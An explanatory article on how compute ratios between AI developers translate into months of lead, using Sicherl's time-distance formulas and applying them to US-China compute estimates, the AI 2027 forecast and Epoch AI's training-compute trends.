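# How unequal or slowing compute growth changes the time lead a compute ratio is worth

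## How a compute ratio becomes a number of months

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and they need more chips to run the finished systems for customers. "Compute" is the computing power these chips provide. Training with more compute has tended to produce better models, so governments and companies watch closely who holds how much.

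According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. Dividing the first share by the second gives a compute ratio of about 14 (calculated). Here and below, "calculated" marks a figure that no source gives but that follows from the formulas or from published numbers.

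A compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's on the same date. The leader is the side with more compute, even if it doesn't have the best models. The ratio measures the gap on one day, but much of the argument about AI policy concerns time, because the side with more compute usually gets to a new capability first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models this sequence, with the largest investor in compute attaining a capability while smaller investors must wait for training to become cheaper. The length of that wait depends on how fast compute grows, so the same ratio can stand for one year or for five.

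Compute can mean either installed compute or training compute. Installed compute is all the AI chips that a company or country has in use, whether it owns or rents them. Since chips differ in power, analysts convert them into a standard unit, usually the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's to get its "H100-equivalent". This figure reflects rated speed, which can differ from speed in practice. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Converting a ratio of either kind of compute into months requires the growth rate of that same kind.

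The growth factor is the number by which compute multiplies in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which is a growth factor of about 4x. Other measures of compute have different growth factors. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the number of H100-equivalents sold per quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

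### Three lengths of time on one pair of curves

Suppose a leader has 800,000 standard chips and a follower has 100,000, a ratio of 8. The leader's stock has been growing 4x a year and continues to, while the follower's grows 8x a year. All the numbers in the table are calculated.

| Date | Leader's chips | Follower's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months ago | 100,000 | 4,400 |
| Today | 800,000 | 100,000 |
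| In 12 months | 3,200,000 | 800,000 |
| In 36 months | 51,200,000 | 51,200,000 |

The backward lag is how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. The follower has 100,000 chips now and the leader had that many 18 months ago, so the backward lag is 18 months. The only growth that affects it is the leader's past growth, and anyone with good records of the leader's chips can look it up.

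Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the number of chips the leader has now. Here it is 12 months, because the follower grows eightfold in a year. It is a forecast, because it depends on the follower's future growth. The name can mislead, because the follower is still behind after those 12 months. It has the 800,000 chips that the leader has today, but by then the leader has 3.2 million.

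Overtaking time is how long the follower takes to match the leader's compute while both keep growing. In the example it is 36 months, three times the catch-up time. It is finite only if the follower grows faster than the leader, and calculating it requires a growth forecast for both.

"The follower is a year behind" and "the follower is a year and a half behind" can both be true of the same two companies on the same day, and neither means that they will be level within two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a model of an agreed pause in AI development, makes a similar distinction for AI capability. It separates the "calendar lag" (the backward lag) from the catch-up time, which is the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to draw level with a halted leader, because much of its progress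 comes from diffusion, the spread of methods and results from the leader, and there is less left to pick up as the gap closes. Both figures are assumptions taken from an earlier forecast, but they show that when the follower's speed depends on the gap, its current lag is a poor guide to how long it will take to catch up.

### Sicherl's time distance

The arithmetic behind these measures comes from development economics and predates the AI debate. Economists usually compare two countries at a single date, by the difference or ratio between their incomes. *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Pavle Sicherl, 1987) proposed also fixing a level of income, or of anything else that grows, and counting the years between the dates at which the two countries reach it. Sicherl called this S-distance, or time distance. On a graph with time along the bottom, it is the horizontal distance between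 the two countries' curves, while the usual comparison is the vertical distance.

For steady exponential growth, time distance and ratio are tied together by logarithms. Write R for the ratio, and r for a growth rate in the continuous sense, which is the natural logarithm (ln) of the growth factor. Growth of 4x a year then has a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the terms used above, Sicherl's results are:

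- backward lag = ln(R) ÷ leader's growth rate
- catch-up time = ln(R) ÷ follower's future growth rate
- overtaking time = ln(R) ÷ (follower's growth rate − leader's growth rate)

The first formula comes from tracing the leader's compute back in time. Each year back divides it by the leader's annual growth factor, and the lag is the number of years it takes to divide it by R in total. In logarithms, the number of years times the growth rate equals ln(R). The second formula is the same calculation run forward along the follower's curve. For the third, the compute ratio shrinks because each year multiplies it by the leader's growth factor and divides it by the follower's larger one, so its logarithm falls each year by the difference between the two growth rates. The two sides are level when that logarithm reaches zero.

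Sicherl called the backward lag the "ex-post" time distance and the catch-up time the "ex-ante" one. The distinction mattered to him because policy can still change the ex-ante distance but not the ex-post one. He illustrated it with a graph of wages in which men had the women's present wage 12 years ago, and women will have the men's present wage in 10 years. The two numbers differ because women's wages grow faster in the example than men's did. Sicherl did not say when the wages would be equal, but if both growth rates hold, the formulas give 60 years (calculated, from 1/10 − 1/12 = 1/60), which is 50 years longer than the catch-up time.

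Sicherl's main conclusion is that time distance falls as growth rises. If income growth for two groups rises from 3% to 5% a year, the ratio between their incomes stays the same and the absolute gap widens faster, but the time distance shrinks. For incomes 40% apart, it drops from about 11 years to about 7 (calculated). Sicherl remarked that in such a case one interest group could argue that inequality had grown, another that it had stayed the same and a third that it had declined, each using a correct statistic.

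A larger ratio can be worth less time if the indicator is growing faster. In Yugoslavia in 1971, the more developed regions had 2.44 times as many cars per person as the less developed ones, the largest ratio among the twelve indicators that Sicherl compared. It was worth only 4.1 years, because car ownership in the richer regions was growing by more than 20% a year. The smallest ratio, 1.13, was for the share of the population in the labour force, which grew by 0.3% a year, and the lag was 40.7 years. In the European Union in 2010, women's life expectancy was less than 8% higher than men's, but Sicherl (2013) found in *Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU* that men had only then reached the level women had reached 27 years earlier.

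Sicherl's figures for hourly wages in Finnish manufacturing show how a slowdown in growth changes the lag. Men earned 1.43 times as much as women in 1969, 1.37 times in 1976 and 1.31 times in 1981, but the backward lag fell from 11 years to seven and then rose back to 11. Men's real wages had grown about 5% a year until 1976 and then stood still for five years. Those five years counted towards the lag but accounted for almost none of the wage gap, so the smaller ratio in 1981 was worth more years than the larger one in 1976. At the 1.3% annual growth that Sicherl estimated for women's wages after 1976, women would have needed even longer, about 21 years, to reach men's 1981 wage (calculated).

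### A ratio of eight

The same formulas apply to compute, but with far higher growth rates. If the leader again has eight times the follower's compute and both grow 4x a year, the backward lag is ln 8 / ln 4 = 2.08 / 1.39 = 1.5 years, or 18 months. Catch-up time is also 18 months, because the follower grows at the same rate as the leader. Overtaking time is infinite. A year later both have four times as much compute, so the ratio is still 8 and both lags are still 18 months. This equal-growth baseline is the only simple case in which one can speak of "the" lead without saying which kind.

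An 8x compute ratio is three doublings. If both sides' compute grows 4x a year, it doubles every six months, so the ratio is worth a lead of 18 months. If both grow 2x a year, a doubling takes 12 months and the same ratio is worth 36 months. The table gives the lead in months for several growth factors, assuming both sides grow steadily and at the same rate.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Worth of a ratio of 8 | A case of such growth |
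|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 5.2 months | 15.5 months | Training compute of frontier models since 2020 |
| 4x | 6 months | 18 months | OpenAI's installed compute in 2024 and 2025 |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 23 months | The world's installed AI compute in 2025 |
| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 27 months | AI compute sold per quarter since 2024 |
| 2x | 12 months | 36 months | Hypothetical |
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 61.5 months | Hypothetical |

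The lead in months grows much more slowly than the compute ratio. Doubling the ratio from 8 to 16 adds one doubling time, which is six months if compute grows 4x a year. An error of a factor of two in a chip count therefore changes the estimated lead by six months at that growth rate, and by a year at 2x. Better algorithms, the second source of progress, would not change the ratio if both sides gained from them equally. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point about effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms: "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap".

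Estimates of installed compute are uncertain enough to change the lag by several months. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had about 2.8 times the installed compute of SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI developer, at the end of 2025. At 4x annual growth, that is a backward lag of nine months (calculated). Epoch AI's 90% ranges are 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 551,000 to 700,000 for SpaceXAI. Pairing the opposite ends of the two ranges gives a lag of five to 12 months (calculated), though both estimates are unlikely to be off by that much in opposite directions.

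If the leader continues at 4x and the follower slows to 3x, the backward lag today is still 18 months, because the leader's past growth is unchanged. Catch-up time is ln 8 divided by ln 3, or about 23 months. The follower will never overtake the leader at these rates, so the third formula gives minus seven years, meaning that the two sides would have been level seven years ago if they had always grown at these rates.

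The ratio also no longer stays at 8. It grows by a third each year and doubles in about two years and five months (calculated). Epoch AI uses the same growth factors to show that two companies that quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples would double their share of that total in about two and a half years. OpenAI's compute did quadruple in 2025 while the world's tripled, but Epoch AI warns that this record is too short to establish a stable trend.

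### Growth that speeds up or slows down

Real growth is rarely steady, and then no single growth rate can go into the formula. The general rule is to add growth up piece by piece. For the backward lag, start today and go back through the leader's past, adding its growth (in logarithms) month by month until the sum equals ln(R). The number of months it took is the lag. For catch-up time, go forward through the follower's future growth until the sum equals ln(R). For overtaking time, add up the difference between the follower's growth and the leader's. In mathematical notation the first two are

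∫ r_leader(s) ds from t − L to t = ln R(t)

∫ r_follower(s) ds from t to t + C = ln R(t)

where t is today, L is the backward lag and C the catch-up time. With constant rates these turn back into Sicherl's formulas.

A follower with one-eighth of the leader's compute needs three doublings to reach the leader's current level. If the follower's compute grows 4x over the next year and 2x a year after that, it completes two doublings in the first 12 months and the third in the next 12, so its catch-up time is 24 months.

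The rule also works on actual records. Suppose a company had one-eighth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, or about 218,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's compute stock grew by a factor of 4.5 during 2025, which accounts for the first 12 months of the lag and leaves a factor of about 1.8. OpenAI grew by a factor of 3.7 in 2024, so the remainder adds a little over five months. If growth was steady within each year, the calculated backward lag is just over 17 months. The rounded figure of 4x a year gave 18, so in this case the simple formula is off by less than a month. It would be much less accurate for a leader whose growth had recently changed a lot, as in Finland.

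Growth need not be exponential. A company that buys the same number of chips every year grows linearly, so its growth factor falls as its stock gets bigger. For linear growth, Sicherl calculates the lag by dividing the absolute gap by the amount added per year. A leader with 800,000 chips that has added 200,000 a year had the follower's 100,000 three and a half years ago (calculated), compared with 18 months ago for a leader whose stock had quadrupled every year. Sicherl also notes that the choice of curve matters only for the formulas. Anyone who has the leader's full record can read the lag directly from it.

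*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) applies this method to ten technologies and 185 countries. For each technology and country, it calculates how many years earlier the United States had last used the technology as intensively as the country did. Uruguay's electricity production per person in 1990 matched that of the United States in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States in 1989. The definition uses the last such year because a leader's level can fall as well as rise, and so pass the follower's present level more than once. Calculating a lag therefore requires a long history of the leader's usage but only one observation of the follower's.

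### What keeps the lead constant

Equal growth rates keep the compute ratio constant, but not necessarily the backward lag. The lag stays constant if the follower is growing as fast as the leader was when it had the follower's present level of compute. For a lag of 18 months, this means the leader's growth rate 18 months ago. The lag shortens if the follower grows faster than that and lengthens if it grows more slowly. Its rate of change, in years per year, is one minus the ratio of the follower's growth rate today to the leader's growth rate one lag ago.

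Comin and colleagues make this point about national income. Economists who test whether poor countries catch up normally compare growth over the same years, but a lag depends on growth at the same stage of development. Ireland was 56 years behind the United States in income per person in 1950 and 13 years behind in 2000, so in 50 years it rose from the American level of 1894 to that of 1987. Argentina's lag grew from 16 years to 59 over the same period, so it rose only from the American level of 1934 to that of 1941 (calculated).

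Catch-up time stays constant if the follower, when it reaches the leader's present level, is growing as fast as the leader is today. This is the same condition as for a constant backward lag, applied on the day of arrival, because today's catch-up time equals the backward lag measured on that day.

The ratio and the months both stay constant only if the two sides grow at the same rate as each other on every date and the leader grows as fast now as it did one lag ago. Steady growth at a common rate meets both conditions, but a common slowdown meets only the first. If both sides drop from 4x to 2x a year on the same day, the ratio remains 8, but the follower now grows at 2x from a level the leader passed while growing at 4x. Catch-up time immediately becomes 36 months, provided the slower growth lasts, and the backward lag begins to lengthen from 18 months towards 36.

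The backward lag can also stay constant while the ratio changes. If the follower repeats the leader's history exactly, 18 months late, it slows from 4x to 2x a year 18 months after the leader does. The lag stays at 18 months throughout, but the ratio shrinks from 8 to about 2.8 (calculated), which equals 18 months of growth at 2x a year.

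## The AI 2027 authors' forecast of a steady ratio and a lead of three to six months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. It puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones in 2026. Many readers thought this underrated China, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, answered them in a 2025 essay, *Why America Wins*. The essay puts China three to six months behind through 2028 and attributes the lag mainly to compute.

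The AI 2027 authors estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and all other countries 10%. That gives the United States a compute ratio of 5 over China. They expect the shares to stay about the same through 2027, which means they expect compute in the two countries to grow at about the same rate.

AI 2027 forecasts a steady ratio mainly because of chip supply. The best AI chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on American and allied equipment, and since 2022 the United States has barred it from selling advanced chips to China. AI 2027 assumes that smugglers will keep evading the controls with about the same success. It also allows for more production inside China but expects this to come too slowly to matter by 2027. Huawei, China's biggest chip company, still relied on TSMC for the silicon in its best chips,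 and the domestic manufacturer SMIC had lower yields and worse performance.

Spending also favours the United States. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones, and the authors tentatively estimate that export controls made compute 60% more expensive for them. At those spending levels and prices, American companies would be adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones (calculated). The authors' inputs therefore suggest that the ratio of total compute will slowly rise above 5, although they conclude that the gap is on track to stay the same size.

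### Countries and projects

A fivefold compute ratio should be worth much more than six months. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027. At that rate, a fivefold ratio is worth 24 months, and even at 4x a year it is worth 14 (both calculated from the growth rates).

The authors explain the difference by how each country divides its chips. Each model comes out of one project, so the lead depends on how much compute the largest project on each side can use. Both countries spread their chips over many companies and over uses other than AI development, but in the scenario China pools most of its chips in a single national project, while American compute stays scattered. The shares in the table come from the essay, and the ratios are calculated.

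| Share of the world's AI compute | When the authors wrote | Their forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 75% |
| China | 15% | 15% |
| Ratio between the countries | 5 | 5 |
| Leading American project | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| Leading Chinese project | 1% (DeepSeek) | 10% |
| Ratio between the projects | 10–15 | 1.5–2 |

The compute ratio between the United States and China stays the same, but the ratio between their leading projects falls by more than four-fifths. AI 2027 uses this as a cautious case for an American lead, since China centralises almost all its compute within about two years and the United States centralises barely any. If the United States also pooled two-thirds of its chips, the ratio between the projects would return to 5 (calculated).

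China could pool its chips this fast because its stock is growing quickly. In *AI 2027*, the government sends over 80% of new chips to one site, the Centralized Development Zone. When a stock grows 2.25x in a year, 56% of the chips at the end of the year are new. Sending 80% of new chips to one place puts 44% of the country's compute there after one year and 64% after two (calculated), without moving any old chips. Those figures are close to the scenario's "almost 50%" during 2026 and to the essay's 10 points out of 15. The summary of *AI 2027* compares the finished zone, with 10% of the world's compute, to a single top American lab.

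Pooling chips can close the gap only once. During the pooling, the Chinese project's compute grows much faster than China's total stock, but a project that already has most of a country's chips can't keep growing faster than the country's stock for long.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) draws the same distinction from similar shares, 77% for the United States and 12% for China. It compares compute to factory equipment, because a manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but not many products or large volumes. On this view, the national ratio affects how many leading companies a country can support and how widely it can use AI, while a single training run needs only a fraction of the country's compute. A country's best model could therefore be only months behind even if its total compute is years behind.

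### What a ratio of 1.5 to 2 is worth

If the leader's compute grows 4x a year, a ratio of 1.5 to 2 gives a backward lag of 3.5 to 6 months (calculated). Dean forecasts slightly slower growth for the leading company. In that forecast, the world's compute grows 2.25x a year through better chips (1.35x) and more of them (1.65x), and the leading company's share grows about 1.5x a year. Together these make 3.4x a year, at which the same ratios give a lag of 4 to 7 months (calculated).

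Both results are close to the scenario's three to six months, but the AI Futures Project's essay contains no such conversion. The project based its figure on a wider judgement that also covered algorithms, talent, energy and espionage. It expects methods to leak both ways between American and Chinese companies, which would keep either country from getting far ahead in algorithms. In the scenario, China also steals a finished American model in February 2027. The project gives talent little weight because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of automated research, a thousandfold increase in top-level researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 25, so a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make little difference.

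The same arithmetic overestimates the lead at the time AI 2027 was written. With compute growing 4x a year, a ratio of 10 to 15 between the leading American project and DeepSeek would be worth 20 to 23 months (calculated), but AI 2027 put all the big companies in both countries within about a year of each other. It attributed the smaller gap to leaking algorithms. The close match between the calculated and forecast leads for 2027 is therefore weak evidence that compute alone determines the lead.

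Catch-up time would be longer than the backward lag. Dean expects China to devote 90% of its AI compute to the national effort by the end of 2027, so it would have almost no more compute to pool. If the project then grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI compute, at 2.25x a year, it would need six to ten months to reach the level the American leader had at the end of 2027 (calculated).

### After 2027

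The authors do not expect equal growth to last. With weak enforcement of export controls, they expect a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to near zero by 2030. With strong enforcement, they expect the lead to be larger in 2027 and to last beyond 2035.

A lead near zero by 2030 means an overtaking time of about three years, counted from the end of 2027. To close a ratio of 1.5 to 2 in that time, the Chinese project's growth factor would have to be 14 to 26% higher than the American project's, for example 2.6x to 2.8x a year against 2.25x. To close a ratio of 5 between the two countries as a whole, China's growth factor would have to be 71% higher. Parity between the leading projects would clearly be easier to reach than parity between the countries. The essay gives only the dates, and the growth figures here are calculated.

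Chinese factories alone probably could not supply that extra growth. Even with weak enforcement, the authors expect China to make significant numbers of its own chips only in the early 2030s. A later forecast by Epoch AI gives Nvidia 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's compute at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028 (calculated). To draw level by 2030, a Chinese project would need many imported, smuggled or rented chips.

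The date matters because the authors expected the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when AI systems would take over AI research and greatly speed it up. They wrote that China would be in a strong position if this did not happen until the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, it put the speedup between mid-2028 and mid-2030. With weak enforcement, the American lead would be running out by then.

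### The forecast against the figures for 2026

The forecast for the American share has been largely accurate so far. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 何 (2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute at the end of 2025.

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what the estimate includes. According to 何, Epoch AI's analysis of October 2026 gives China about 10% of the compute but 18% of the AI chips, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of 20 million. Of China's total, about 450,000 were smuggled and just over a million were in data centres abroad that Chinese companies could use remotely. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is much lower, at just over 5%, because it leaves out both groups. ChinaTalk's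 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million gives a share of 9% to 24% (calculated). The smuggled part is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A Chinese estimate of computing capacity in general puts the two countries much closer together, but its figures are not comparable with shares of advanced AI chips. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%.

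The world's stock of AI compute has grown faster than Dean forecast. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Luke Emberson estimates growth of about 3.3x a year since 2022. The total is still close to the forecast because Dean started from a higher figure for 2024. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million sold by then.

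| | Forecast in 2025 | Latest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| American share | 75% | 75% |
| Chinese share | 12–15% | 10–14% |
| Ratio between the countries (calculated) | 5–6.3 | 5.4–7.5 |
| Growth of the world's stock | 2.25x a year | 3.3x a year |
| Worth of the ratio (calculated) | 24–27 months | 17–20 months |

The ratio is probably somewhat larger than *AI 2027* forecast, but it is worth less time because compute has grown faster. The lead could lengthen if growth slows or the ratio rises. Quarterly sales are growing 2.5x a year, already slower than during a surge in 2023, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, and a ratio of 7.5 will be worth 26 months (calculated). As for the ratio, 何's figures show that the United States acquired 72% of all AI compute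 added since 2022 but 78% in the first half of 2026, though some of that gain may have come from the shares of countries other than China.

Among American companies, compute is concentrating slightly faster than forecast. Dean forecast that the leading company would use 9% of the world's AI compute around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 10 to 15% for OpenAI. But the leader is less far ahead than expected. AI 2027 put its American rivals three to nine months behind, and the authors' 2026 review puts the gap at zero to two months. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI also had only 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, which is a lead of less than a month if compute grows 4x a year (calculated).

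The estimates for China do not show compute being pooled on the scale the scenario describes. ChinaTalk's second, demand-based estimate divides Chinese training among five major labs, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military-linked developers, and puts dedicated training clusters at only about 128,000 H100-equivalents. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

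If China had pooled two-thirds of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate by the end of 2025, the combined project would have had about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.74 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the chips located abroad for large training runs. Without those chips, the project would have had about 1.2 million, giving OpenAI about 1.5 times as much compute and a lead of three to four months if compute grows 4x a year (all calculated). As long as China's compute stays divided among many developers, the ratio between the leading US and Chinese projects is probably well above the forecast range.

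## Epoch AI's finding that Chinese training compute grew more slowly than the rest of the world's

*AI 2027* assumed that compute in China and the United States would grow at about the same rate. But Epoch AI found that between late 2021 and January 2025, the training compute of top Chinese language models grew 2.9x a year, compared with 4.8x a year for top models from the rest of the world. At 2.9x a year, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level the others had already reached.

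The finding doesn't directly contradict the forecast in *AI 2027*, which was about each country's total stock of chips. A country's training compute can fall behind even if it keeps its share of the world's chips.

### How Epoch AI measured the two trends

Epoch AI began with the 2,361 AI models in its database on 7 January 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in China. In each group it kept the "rolling top 10", meaning models that ranked among the group's ten largest by training compute when they came out. From these it took the language models released since 2018, including multimodal ones, which also handle images or sound. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Comparing only the largest model at each date would have tracked the frontier more closely, but would have given too few data points for a reliable trend.

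Epoch AI first picked the top ten models from all types of AI, then kept only the language models among them. This order affects the result. Language models' compute grew unusually fast before 2020 because they were still catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and picking the top ten first removed most of that growth.

Epoch AI then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time, so the slope of each line gives a growth factor. Each line could have one breakpoint, a month when the growth rate changes, with or without an upward jump in compute. Epoch AI chose a line for the Chinese models that bends in October 2021 and rises 2.9x a year afterwards, and a line with no breakpoint for the other models.

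### Two years to catch up, but 16 months behind

The two years are a catch-up time, so they don't mean that China was two years behind in January 2025.

If Chinese training compute grows 2.9x a year and would take two years to reach the rest of the world's current level, that level is 2.9 × 2.9 = 8.4 times China's current level (calculated). The ratio is approximate because Epoch AI rounded the catch-up time to two years. A catch-up time of 1.75 years would imply a ratio of 6.4, and one of 2.25 years would imply a ratio of 11 (both calculated).

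At the rest of the world's growth rate of 4.8x per year, the same 8.4x ratio gives a backward lag of ln 8.4 / ln 4.8 = 2.13 / 1.57 = 1.36 years, or about 16 months (calculated). The rest of the world had therefore passed China's January 2025 level in about September 2023.

The difference between 16 and 24 months comes entirely from the growth rates. At 4.8x and 2.9x a year, catch-up time is 47% longer than the backward lag, whatever the compute ratio (calculated). scaling01's blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in model capability, with a longer "forward-looking gap" than "backward-looking gap".

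If both trends continued, the ratio of the rest of the world's training compute to China's would grow by a factor of 4.8 / 2.9 = 1.66 each year. By January 2027, China would have reached the rest of the world's January 2025 level, a backward lag of 24 months. The rest of the world's compute would have grown 23-fold over those two years, so the ratio would be 23. China would need another 35 months to reach the rest of the world's January 2027 level (the catch-up time), but would never overtake the rest of the world (all calculated).

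### How much depends on the choice of trend line

Epoch AI chose between types of trend line using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. When two types scored almost the same, it chose the one that better predicted AI models left out of the fit, or the simpler one if they predicted about equally well. If it had always chosen the type with the best score, it would have estimated that Chinese training compute grew 3.5x a year after a jump in April 2021, and that compute elsewhere has grown 4.3x a year since December 2019. Using the 3.5x trend, Epoch AI estimates China's catch-up time at about 1.5 years.

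| | Preferred fits | Alternative fits |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in China | 2.9x a year | 3.5x a year |
| Growth elsewhere | 4.8x a year | 4.3x a year |
| Catch-up time | 24 months | 18 months |
| Compute ratio, January 2025 (calculated) | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Backward lag (calculated) | 16 months | 15 months |
| Growth of the ratio (calculated) | 1.66x a year | 1.23x a year |
| Ratio in January 2027 if the trends hold (calculated) | 23 | 10 |

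The backward lag hardly changes, but the catch-up time falls by a quarter. Faster Chinese growth accounts for a little over half of that fall, since a ratio of 8.4 would take about 20 months to close if Chinese compute grew 3.5x a year. The rest comes from the alternative fit's smaller ratio (calculated).

The forecasts for later years are much more sensitive to the choice of fits, because the difference between the two growth rates determines how fast the ratio grows, and a modest change in each rate can more than halve that difference. The ratio doubles about every 16 months with the preferred fits and about every 40 months with the alternative fits (calculated). Both pairs match the data about equally well, so the data to January 2025 don't show whether the gap was widening quickly or slowly.

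Epoch AI's other checks gave results between these two. The largest single models grew 3.1x a year in China and 4.2x elsewhere, so the ratio between them grew by 1.35x a year (calculated). Allowing shorter line segments reduced the growth rate outside China to 4.4x a year. Chinese training compute grew more slowly in every version.

### Weak points in the data, and the date of the break

Many companies don't publish how much compute they use, so Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores for 11 important models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used models whose compute is known to see how scores rise with compute, then estimated how much compute would produce each of the 11 models' scores.

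In a later list of large models, Epoch AI tested this kind of estimate on models with known compute and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. An error of 2.2x in a single model equals about six months of growth at 4.8x a year (calculated). Such errors affect a trend through 60 models much less, unless most of them go in the same direction. Including the 11 estimates made no noticeable difference to the main results.

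Thinner coverage of Chinese models could matter more. Epoch AI made a special effort to find them, and used its full database because its list of notable models had left many out. It still warns that coverage may be worse for China, though it thinks the problem is limited among the largest models. The true Chinese growth rate is higher than 2.9x if the missing models are mostly recent and large, but it could be lower if they are mostly older.

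The United States introduced chip export controls in October 2022, a year after the break in the Chinese trend, and the alternative fit puts the break even earlier. The controls cannot have caused a slowdown that began before them, although they may have kept growth low afterwards. The regression is a poor test of their effect because it allowed only one break per group and so could not detect a second slowdown after 2022.

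### What later estimates show

Epoch AI's figures cover the years up to January 2025, before most of the models now in use came out. Its later estimates for individual models suggest that the leading American training runs used much more compute than the Chinese ones, but the ratio varies widely depending on which models are compared. The table shows some of the data Epoch AI compiled to compare American and Chinese capabilities.

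| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4×10²⁴ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5×10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5×10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ |

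Grok 4 used 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, but GPT-5 used only 4.4 times as much. At 4.8x annual growth, those ratios correspond to leads of 27 months and 11 months (all calculated). Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for all three models speculative. The dates alone suggest a long lag in compute, since Alibaba appears to have trained Qwen3-Max with less compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier. Chinese models trailed in capability by only about seven months on average.

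The known Chinese training runs hardly grew during 2025. DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August, used 6% more compute than DeepSeek-V3 (calculated), and the leading openly available models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI each used between 4×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁴ operations. Some earlier Chinese models used more compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models puts ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5×10²⁵ operations, slightly above GPT-4, and Zhipu's GLM-4 at 1.2×10²⁵, nearly three times as much as the company's GLM-4.5 of August 2025 (calculated).

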